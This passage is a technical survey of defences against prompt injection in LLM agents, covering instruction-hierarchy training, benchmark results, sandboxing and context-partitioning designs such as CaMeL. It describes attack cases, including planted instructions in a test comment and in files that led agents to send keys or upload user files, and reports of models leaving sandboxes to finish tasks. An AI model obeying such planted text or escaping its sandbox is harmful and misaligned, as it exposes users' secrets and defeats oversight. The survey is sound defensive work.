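The most similar published attack class is logic-layer prompt control injection, which Huang, Atta and Mehmood proposed as a new class of vulnerability in a February 2026 post for the Cloud Security Alliance. A payload enters through user input, an API call or an uploaded file, and the system stores it. An event or date later triggers the payload, and the agent carries out an unauthorised action. The delay between storage and trigger resembles splitting, although a single payload can contain everything the attack needs. The proposed class also includes malicious tools and changes to an agent's role through its memory, which would count as promotion here.

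There is little evidence that it is a separate class. The post reports that tests on several major platforms revealed "varying security postures", but it names no platform and gives no success rates. MPBench measured both stored payloads and delayed triggers, so those are real. It is less clear whether a new name for the combination helps defenders, because anyone defending against memory poisoning would already consider the proposed controls, such as risk scoring for prompts and integrity checks on memory.

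### Training a model to keep the ranking

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, and suggested ranking instructions by three privilege levels: system, user and tool. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, first by having it imitate good answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

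Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, now let the conflicts grow harder during training. Each exercise has a higher-ranked instruction, such as an order never to reveal a certain PIN, and a gap for a lower-ranked message. A second model, without safety guardrails, drafts that message, tests whether it makes the model in training break the higher-ranked instruction, and revises it until it stops or runs out of attempts. A short program then checks the responses of the model in training, and those that followed the higher-ranked instruction earn a reward.

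The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects a problem with the ranking rather than the task. Some look forbidden but are allowed, such as a request for a password that the system prompt declares public. Without these tasks, a model could earn its reward by refusing everything.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score over 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly one attack in eight still worked. In ordinary use, a score for how well users liked the responses fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40. The score on conflicts between the system and developer ranks stayed at 86%.

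Other work in 2026 addresses gaps in the training data. The gravity-weighted method extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of higher-ranked instructions more heavily. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) adds conflicts that involve images, which earlier training left out even though an attacker can write an instruction in a picture.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) adds training on conflicts between whole goals. The training uses pairs of outputs and shifts the model towards the one that obeys the higher-ranked instruction. Two models trained this way followed the ranking better on four benchmarks and did about as well as before on tasks without a conflict. Goal conflicts resemble an injection more closely than formatting conflicts do, because an email that asks the agent to forward a contract gives it a rival goal.

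*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* divides the model's task into three stages, which helps locate where training has failed. The model must find the instructions in the context, work out which remain in force, and write a response that follows them. It can rank the instructions correctly in its reasoning and still write a response that doesn't follow that ranking.

### Marking the source inside the model

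Some researchers have changed the model to help it keep track of where text came from. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Instructional segment embedding adds a second list that marks the token's source as system instructions, user instructions, data or the model's own output. *Seeing Through Conflicts* describes this as an extension of positional embeddings, which record each token's position in the text. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) calls the gain modest, at 15% to 18% over the baseline.

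Architectural Separation of Instructions and Data (ASIDE) applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in data such as an email. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use the difference. Red Hat prefers ASIDE because the application decides what counts as data. Instructional segment embedding also needs something outside the model to assign each token to a segment, which weakens this argument.

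With structured queries, the application passes instructions and data in separate fields and deletes any reserved markers from the data. The model's developers train it to ignore instructions in the data field.

These methods could make imitation harder, because every token carries the mark and an attacker who controls only the wording cannot change it. They don't prevent promotion, because if the harness loads a poisoned memory entry as system text, every token in it gets the system mark. They also require access to the model itself, so a developer who rents a closed model has to wait for its maker to adopt them.

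### How often models keep the ranking

Early tests found that models often failed to follow the system prompt when the user's instructions conflicted with it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. It combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and ran each combination twice, swapping which instruction was in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 cases that a program could check. Given only one of the two instructions, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in an average of 10% to 46% of cases. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-4o averaged 41%, less than the 46% averaged by the smaller GPT-4o mini.

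McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the security company HiddenLayer, report much better figures in *IH-Benchmark*, though for different tests. They ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts, some of them in simulated agents for coding, retail and health support. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases. They upheld the user's request against text in a tool result, the conflict that matters for injection, in 69.6%. When tasks contained no conflict, the same models passed 97% to 98% of them, so most of the failures came from the conflict itself.

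Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool result, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4%. Grok 4.20 upheld the system prompt in 92.7% of cases but the user's request in only 61.2%, so a developer who tests one kind of conflict learns little about the other.

An attack's success also depends on what the planted text asks for. Models kept to limits on disclosing information in 80.3% of cases but to the required format in only 49.8%. When a tool result told them to misreport its contents, they resisted in 45.4% of cases. A planted email would therefore be more likely to make the office assistant falsify a summary than leak a file. A false summary can still do lasting damage if the assistant stores it.

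Warnings in the system prompt raised average resistance to planted instructions from 63.4% with no warning to 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5% in all three conditions. McCauley and colleagues used fixed templates for the planted text, so even Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score does not show that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

Rankings with many levels are harder for models to follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In about half the tasks, the model has to write a short program and is given 12 style rules, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces, each tagged with a numerical rank. To pass, the program has to work and obey every rule that outranks the rules it conflicts with. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%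 of all tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

All-or-nothing scoring makes these numbers look worse, and human checks of the tasks suggest that even a perfect model might reach only about 80%. But the levels also make the tasks harder. When Zhang, Li and colleagues went from six levels with no conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts, keeping the number of rules to obey constant, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 24.1 percentage points. GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with a lot of reasoning. On the same tasks, its score fell by 8.4 points when the tags expressed the same order in a different notation.

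This test involved no attacker and put all the conflicting rules in the same message, so it measures whether models can keep track of a long ranking, not whether they resist manipulation. The practical consequence for developers is to use few ranks. If the employer's and user's files conflict on house style, for example, the harness can resolve the conflict in advance by passing the model only the winning rule.

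### A tendency or a boundary

A trained ranking takes little work for developers to use. The developer only has to give each message the right role, and the agent keeps all its abilities. One ranking also covers several attacks. Training by Guo and colleagues made GPT-5-Mini better at protecting its system prompt and ignoring planted instructions, and it reduced unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. Developers get such improvements by switching to a newer model.

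The objection to such a ranking is that the model learns it as a habit and nothing enforces it. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might ignore a command in a web page. It may perceive that the command is tool output, which would protect it however the command is worded. Or it may recognise a type of request from training, which would not protect it against every wording. They believe current defences mostly rely on the second, because attackers who adapt their methods still succeed against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

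Red Hat considers trained hierarchies too unreliable because, by its reading, they succeed in only about 95% of cases on the best test. The risk grows when an attacker can keep trying. If each email has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 emails works is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy, but an attacker can vary the emails.

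Red Hat also argues that an agent's architects should decide how much to trust each source, whereas a trained hierarchy leaves much of that decision to the model's makers. The numbered tags that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested would let the architects decide, but models do not yet follow the tags well enough.

On this evidence, a ranking is good enough where a mistake would do little harm. The office assistant can rely on it to choose between the employer's house style and a tone requested in an email. But before sending a signed contract to an address that the user has never written to, the harness itself should check the address instead of relying on the ranking.

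## Sandboxing the agent's code, files and network

The harness runs the message tool, so it can check the address before the office assistant sends a contract. It has much less control over scripts. When the assistant runs a script to turn a spreadsheet into a chart, the harness can check the command that starts the script but not what the script does afterwards. The script can start other programs, called subprocesses, and any of these can open files or contact an outside server.

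Limits set inside the application are not enough, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which NVIDIA's AI Red Team published in January 2026. An application can inspect a command before it runs, but it cannot see or stop what a subprocess does. Attackers exploit this by reaching a forbidden program through a permitted one. For example, if the harness forbids a file-transfer program but allows a test runner, a test can start the file-transfer program. The operating system can apply its limits to the first process and everything that process starts, so starting a program indirectly does not evade them.

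A sandbox designer chooses the isolation mechanism, sets file permissions, limits network access, keeps secrets out of the environment and decides when to destroy it. NVIDIA's three mandatory and six recommended controls cover all five steps and add a rule for exceptions.

| Step | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | | Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's; put the whole code editor and everything it starts inside |
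| Files | No writes outside the workspace; no writes to configuration files anywhere | No reads outside the workspace |
| Network | No connections except to known-good addresses | |
| Secrets | | Inject secrets from outside instead of sharing them with the agent |
| Lifetime | | Stop code, secrets and other material from accumulating |
| Exceptions | | Ask the user every time, even about an action approved before |

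### Choosing the mechanism

Sandboxing mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the host computer the agent's code shares, and above all in whether it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices.

A process-level sandbox runs a program on the user's own system under extra rules. On macOS the usual tool is Seatbelt. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome still relies on it, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026), an account of the coding agent Cursor. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the program a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp blocks dangerous system calls (a program's requests to the kernel). A container has its own files and libraries but still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's system calls. A micro virtual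 machine, such as one run by Firecracker, has its own full kernel on minimal virtual hardware.

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | What an escape requires | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | Kernel, installed programs, any files the rules leave open | A gap in the rules or a kernel flaw | Minimal, according to Anthropic, which gives no figure |
| Container | Kernel | A kernel flaw, or a careless setting that exposes the host | Time to start the container and load its libraries |
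| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, but only through the intermediary | A flaw in the intermediary, and usually another in the host | 2–5 ms per new connection; 20–40% on sequential file reads |
| Micro virtual machine (Firecracker) | Physical hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | A flaw in that software or in the hardware's separation | Low hundreds of milliseconds to boot, plus extra memory |

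The gVisor figures come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents. Those agents waited 500 to 3,000 ms for each model response, so the few milliseconds added per connection made no practical difference. The slower file reads didn't either, but could matter more to a coding agent that compiles a large project.

Developers disagree about whether virtual machines start fast enough to sandbox agents. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every job its own Firecracker virtual machine because these start quickly enough. Haugland rejected virtual machines on Macs as too slow to start and too heavy on memory, and rejected containers because they would run only Linux programs. How often the machine starts may explain part of the difference. If a boot takes 200 ms, starting one machine per job is barely noticeable, but starting a new one for each of 300 commands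 would add a minute.

After booting, a new sandbox must also load the libraries and datasets its code needs, which adds to the wait. *Readie* (2026) proposes restoring a snapshot of a sandbox that already has them in memory, and reports shorter startup and total times on 15,000 scripts. Sandboxing can also cause compatibility problems. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, which passed between 12 and 19 of 23 tests of ordinary capabilities. SideKernel's developers ran the comparison, and their own sandbox tied for first.

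Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, suggests matching the isolation mechanism to the user's ability to supervise the agent. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses a process-level sandbox and asks the user to approve exceptions, because a developer can usually judge a shell command. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because its typical user can't judge shell commands. The office assistant's user can't either, so a virtual machine with no exceptions for her to approve is the better choice.

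Virtual machines can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. When Anthropic ran all of Cowork inside one, any startup failure made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security software on the host also could not inspect the virtual machine. In all three products, the standard mechanisms worked, and the component that failed was a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself. Designers with limited time should therefore review custom components first.

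### Setting file permissions

NVIDIA's rule against writes outside the workspace exists because other programs use the files there without checking them. A shell runs its startup file automatically, so a command added to that file runs outside the sandbox the next time the user opens a terminal. A changed address in another program's settings can send data to the attacker, and a malicious program saved under a familiar name can run in place of the real one.

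The sandbox should also limit which files the agent can read, although NVIDIA only recommends this. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation for Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. Users have to block those paths or turn on a setting that hides their personal folders. OpenAI says Codex's permission profiles can also make chosen files unreadable without affecting writes to the workspace.

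Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. Anthropic warns that a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, can sit inside a permitted folder and lead outside it, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the path.

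Since no list of permitted files fits every user, NVIDIA suggests four tiers:

1. The organisation bans access to critical files, and no user can override the ban.
2. The agent reads and writes freely in its workspace, except for configuration files.
3. Named exceptions cover particular needs, such as reading one specific key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that one case.

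The office assistant's chart script needs very little of this. The harness can give it a read-only copy of the spreadsheet and an empty folder for the chart.

### Protecting the files that instruct the agent

An ordinary workspace sandbox doesn't protect many of the files that control an agent, because they are inside the workspace. Settings files can define hooks, and other files list which Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers to start. MCP is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Skills can contain scripts, and files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md hold standing instructions.

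A script that may write only to the workspace can still add a hook to the project's settings there, because the sandbox treats this as an ordinary write. At the next session, the harness reads the settings and runs the hook, often outside the sandbox and with the user's full access. A change to an instruction file works more slowly but lasts just as long, and it amounts to memory poisoning even though it doesn't use the agent's memory function. If the user shares the project, everyone who copies it receives the change.

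NVIDIA therefore wants the agent blocked from changing these files wherever they are, even with the user's approval, so users would have to edit them themselves. This rule is strict, but an approval prompt would be a poor substitute because few users could judge what a new hook will do months later.

Current coding agents follow the rule only in part. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from changing its settings, skills, hooks, custom commands and MCP lists, and users can lift this protection only by turning off file isolation altogether. Codex makes the workspace's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a project's own CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md among the protected paths. Cursor's published rules protect most of its settings folder but exempt the subfolders for rules, commands, skills and agents. Haugland does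 not explain the exemption, which may exist so that the agent can write rules when the user asks. The code editor Zed does not let its agent request write access to `.git`, because hooks stored there run outside the sandbox.

Write protection also does not help against files that are already poisoned when they arrive. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook the attacker had put in them. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before loading a project's configuration.

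The office assistant has to update its own memory, so it needs a variation on NVIDIA's rule. The harness can keep the memory file outside the workspace and let only the memory function write to it. A hijacked script then cannot modify the file directly, although a hijacked model can still misuse the function.

### Setting egress control

An egress control limits which outside addresses the sandbox may contact. The safest setting is no network access, and the chart script can run without it. Codex starts with the network off for the commands it runs, and Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of permitted domains.

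When code needs the network, the usual design removes every direct connection and leaves only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted traffic. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a network namespace, a private network environment with no connection to the real one. A command that downloads a software package must send its request through the proxy, which checks the domain against a list of permitted ones. Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect. These include most database clients, so users are tempted to run those clients outside the sandbox.

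Codex can apply a similar list, but network access and the filtering proxy are separate settings. A user who turns on network access without the proxy gives the agent's commands unrestricted access to the network.

Domain lists also have technical gaps. A program can hide data in the lookups that translate domain names into numerical addresses, so NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. An attacker who controls a permitted domain can also point it at an address inside the user's own network. Codex checks for this before connecting, but OpenAI describes the check as best-effort and advises a lower-level control where hostile lookups are a concern. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the domain name the program supplies, and by default does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code could disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted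 one. An organisation can close that gap by running its own proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic, but it must then secure that proxy too.

### Keeping secrets out

A script in a sandbox cannot steal a password or key that never enters the sandbox. By default, however, commands in Claude Code inherit the credentials stored in the session's environment, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The October documentation adds that there is no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to name each one.

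In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, little marked them as untrustworthy, and an instruction hierarchy would have given them high priority. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic work in this situation.

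Some tasks need a credential, and several designs let code use one without holding it. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's software and removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks what the agent is sending and to which branch of the project before adding the token. Claude Code can also mask a secret by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value on requests to permitted hosts. However, if Claude Code cannot find the secret in a file it should mask, by default it leaves the real file readable.

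Masking a token prevents a hijacked script from stealing it, but the script can still use it to make any request to the permitted host that the token allows. The token should therefore have narrow permissions and expire soon. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* recommends a broker that issues short-lived tokens for the current task.

### Deciding when to destroy the environment

A sandbox that runs for months accumulates downloaded packages, scripts and cached tokens, and a planted script can remain there until the agent starts a task that is more useful to the attacker. Dartmouth advises destroying the environment after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule from a known-good state. The office assistant can run every script in a new environment because making a chart doesn't require files from the day before. Starting fresh takes more work for a coding agent because it has to reinstall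 a project's software, but restoring a snapshot with the software already installed avoids this. The snapshot has to be taken before any untrusted content enters the environment, or each new sandbox will include any files an attacker has planted.

Destroying the sandbox does not clean anything stored outside it, including shared folders and long-term memory. Anthropic advises that after an unattended run, the user review every path the agent could write to.

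### Defaults and approval prompts

All four coding agents in the table use Seatbelt on macOS, but their other defaults differ. The details come from their developers' own 2026 documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex, run locally | Cursor | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Not stated; a third of requests on supported systems used it in February 2026 | Yes |
| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap, optional seccomp | bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock (kernel rules for file access) and seccomp | bubblewrap |
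| Windows without its Linux subsystem | None | Codex's own sandbox | None | None |

If a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless another setting makes it stop.

Developers adopted sandboxes partly because approval prompts had stopped working. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. A sandboxed agent can act freely inside the boundary and ask only when it needs to cross it. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in its internal use, and Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often. These are the companies' own figures for different measures, and neither figure shows whether users examined the remaining prompts more carefully.

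The remaining prompts matter more, because approving one gives the agent access that the sandbox would otherwise block. NVIDIA says one approval should not cover later uses. In Claude Code, however, answering "yes" to a new domain allows it for the rest of the session, and another option allows it in future sessions too. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may also ask to retry it outside, and if an existing rule permits the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Organisations can turn off these retries, and should wherever an agent reads text from untrusted sources.

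### One pull request against each boundary

*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to review a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and run its tests. A stranger has added a comment to a test file telling AI reviewers to first send a "diagnostic bundle" to a certain address. The bundle is the user's private key for logging in to other computers.

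The first four rows follow the slides, and the last two apply other controls to the same attack.

| Boundary | Effect on the attack | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy of the project | None, because restoring files does not recall a key | The whole attack |
| Approval prompt | Shows the upload command, so the user can refuse | A user who approves without reading |
| File limits | Block the read, because the key is outside the project | Secrets inside the project |
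| Egress control | Blocks the upload to an unapproved address | Approved addresses |
| Write protection for configuration | Stops a test from leaving a hook that tries again later | The upload itself |
| Key kept out of the environment | Leaves nothing to steal | Other data the agent can read |

The approval prompt gives much less protection if the attacker puts the data-stealing instructions in the test's code instead of a comment. The user then sees only a request to run the tests, which is what she asked for. The file and egress limits still work because they apply to the test, which runs as a subprocess.

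Neither of those two limits is enough alone. With Claude Code's sandbox on and its read settings unchanged, the test can read the key, and only egress control stops the upload. But the test could instead print the key in its results, which the agent might then quote in a public review comment. Blocking the read would prevent that. Anthropic also points out that without file limits, a hijacked agent could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

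The "lethal trifecta" in the title is Simon Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data. Reviewing a stranger's code always involves untrusted content, so the designer has to remove one of the other two.

### What a sandbox cannot stop

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, web tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore does not stop Claude's file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts these other components too, but it does not prevent misuse of permitted tools, such as the office assistant's message tool.

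Data can also leave through an address on the permitted list. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic now assumes that permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there. Its repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

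Isolation can also fail outright. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from test environments meant to be isolated.

Even a perfect sandbox cannot keep false information out of an agent's memory. NVIDIA excludes manipulated output from its guidance and leaves users to deal with it. The archive-address attack used only the assistant's mail, memory and message tools, so limits on scripts, files or connections would not have stopped it. To prevent it, the designer has to control what text reaches the model that saves facts and chooses recipients.

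## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

So far, the office assistant has used one model, in one context, to read strangers' emails, save facts and pick recipients. Context partitioning splits such work among separate contexts so that untrusted text never enters the context where a model chooses privileged actions. Stricter separation gives firmer guarantees but leaves the assistant less able to adapt to what it finds.

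### A new chance at every step

An opened email stays in the context, so the model processes it again each time it chooses a step. An instruction planted in the email can therefore fail at step three and still work at step four.

*AgentSys* measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and Slack tasks and 629 attack cases. In undefended runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the planted text arrived with the first tool result. The rate fell to 15.38% for the second result, 5.88% for the third and zero for the fourth. Persistence may not explain the whole drop. When the text arrives with the last result, the agent has no later call in which to obey it, and the tasks may have differed between groups.

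### A separate context for each task, application or tool call

The simplest form of partitioning starts a new context for each task. When the user asks the assistant to send a contract, the emails it summarised that morning are no longer in its context. However, the assistant also loses anything useful from the earlier conversation, and a task that involves both reading mail and sending a message gets no protection.

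*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a related pattern called context minimization, which removes text from the context during a task once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's message, so the instruction is no longer in the context when the model writes its reply.

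Normally, the descriptions of all installed applications share one context, and the model can pass data freely between them. *IsolateGPT* (2024) isolates each application's execution, so a calendar add-on from an outside supplier could not reach the user's mail through a shared context. But this does little to protect an email application that both reads and sends messages, because the attacker needs no other application.

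AgentSys isolates every tool call. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares which fields it expects back, such as a list of names and email addresses. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw result in its own context and fills in the fields, and the harness discards the rest. The worker can call more tools, but if a call could have side effects, a validator model first compares it with the user's request and the list of earlier calls, without seeing any raw results. If the validator rejects the call, another model deletes passages that look like instructions from the tool result, and the worker tries again.

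With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, this reduced attack success from 30.66% to 0.78%. Isolation alone achieved most of that reduction, lowering the rate to 2.19%, compared with 8.62% for the validator and cleaning step without isolation. However, when there was no attack, isolation alone completed 56.10% of tasks, compared with 64.36% for the full system.

The paper also credits the shorter context with better performance on long tasks, where AgentSys scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the undefended agent. On short tasks it scored 4.7 points lower. The paper's figures for short and long tasks are shares of the whole benchmark, not success rates within each group, so the steep drop it reports from short tasks to long ones partly reflects how many tasks each group contains.

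The software checks that the returned result is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but does not guarantee that it matches the declared fields. A text field meant for a name can also hold an instruction. The validator does not check the main agent's own calls, so it would not stop a main agent that obeyed such an instruction. Attacks refined against this design succeeded in 2.06% of cases overall and 6.94% of the banking cases.

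A stricter output format closes this gap. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern, an agent looking for this month's invoices sends each file to a separate model instance that can answer only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but cannot change how the agent treats the other files or tell it to send anything.

### Two models, or a plan made in advance

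Many tasks need more than a yes-or-no answer. The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, lets an agent use free text without showing it to the model that chooses actions. A privileged model receives the user's instructions and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the orchestrator stores the address and gives the privileged model only a placeholder. The privileged model can output a call that sends a message to the placeholder, and the orchestrator fills in the real address when it executes the call. The email's wording can't influence the privileged model, which never receives it, but the address may still be the attacker's.

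A designer can also have the model commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan would be to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text planted in a calendar invitation could change the body of that email but could not add a tool call or change the recipient.

This protection is weaker when the permitted actions are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant whose plan allows only searching for files and moving them. A planted instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A program is more precise than a list of permitted tools because it can fix what each call does. It can still contain loops and conditions.

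The table compares their six patterns.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Context minimization | Text removed after one step cannot influence later ones | Later steps cannot refer back to it |
| Map-reduce | A malicious document affects only its own result | Tasks that do not divide into separate items |
| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Answers may be false, or may leak data the quarantined model was given |
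| Plan, then execute | Untrusted text cannot add a tool outside the plan | The inputs to planned calls can change |
| Code, then execute | The same, with the plan written as a program | The content the program handles can still change |
| Action selector | The model never sees tool results, so they cannot influence it | Anything outside a predefined list of actions |

All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that such an agent's output should not manipulate what agents do later. A false line in the office assistant's memory file does that, so a design that protects only the current task does not meet their standard.

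### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", combines the dual-model pattern with a program written in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Two later papers, *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), describe how it works. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to find the client's new address in her latest email and send the signed contract there.

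1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the client's email in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. Where the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which extracts it.
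4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. These are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the inputs against a security policy, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

The fixed program keeps an attacker from adding actions. But if the program contains a condition, such as "if the email gives no address, ask the user", untrusted text can influence which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a failure because the privileged model wrote both branches.

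The tags and policy protect the data that passes through those actions. For example, a policy could forbid sending private data to anyone not permitted to read it. However, the designer has to write these rules, and CaMeL cannot derive on its own a rule that contracts should never go to an address found in an email.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of a leak that can happen without tags. The quarantined model has access to the user's private notes, and a planted instruction makes it quote them in a reply, which the program then sends. Tags that follow only the data don't always prevent leaks either. If a planted instruction makes an answer depend on the notes, and the program branches on that answer, an observer can learn something about the notes from which branch ran, even if the program never sends any of their text.

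Other successors try to make the guarantees more exact. CaMeLoT checks plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models the CaMeL design mathematically and proves that changing data labelled as untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

### The results with and without CaMeL

The AgentSys paper reran several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is the total token count.

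| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54 | 48.27 | 30.66 | 0.82 million |
| IsolateGPT | 6.25 | 6.39 | 0.00 | Not given |
| CaMeL | 29.97 | 33.39 | 0.00 | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.36 | 52.87 | 0.78 | 3.25 million |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. IsolateGPT had a perfect security score but completed almost no tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its developers' claim that it works "without loss of functionality". An agent that does so little is also hard to hijack, so this score is weak evidence that IsolateGPT's design prevents attacks.

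These results come from a competitor's reruns on a small model from 2024, and CaMeL depends on the privileged model's ability to write a correct program for data it can't see. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, including newer ones, on 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This more favourable result is not independent either, because one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. Still, it's plausible that CaMeL lowers completion rates less as models get better at writing programs.

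The security test used a version of AgentDojo adapted so that several specialised agents share each task. No policies were set, so the test covers only the fixed program, not the tags. Average attack success across the five models fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

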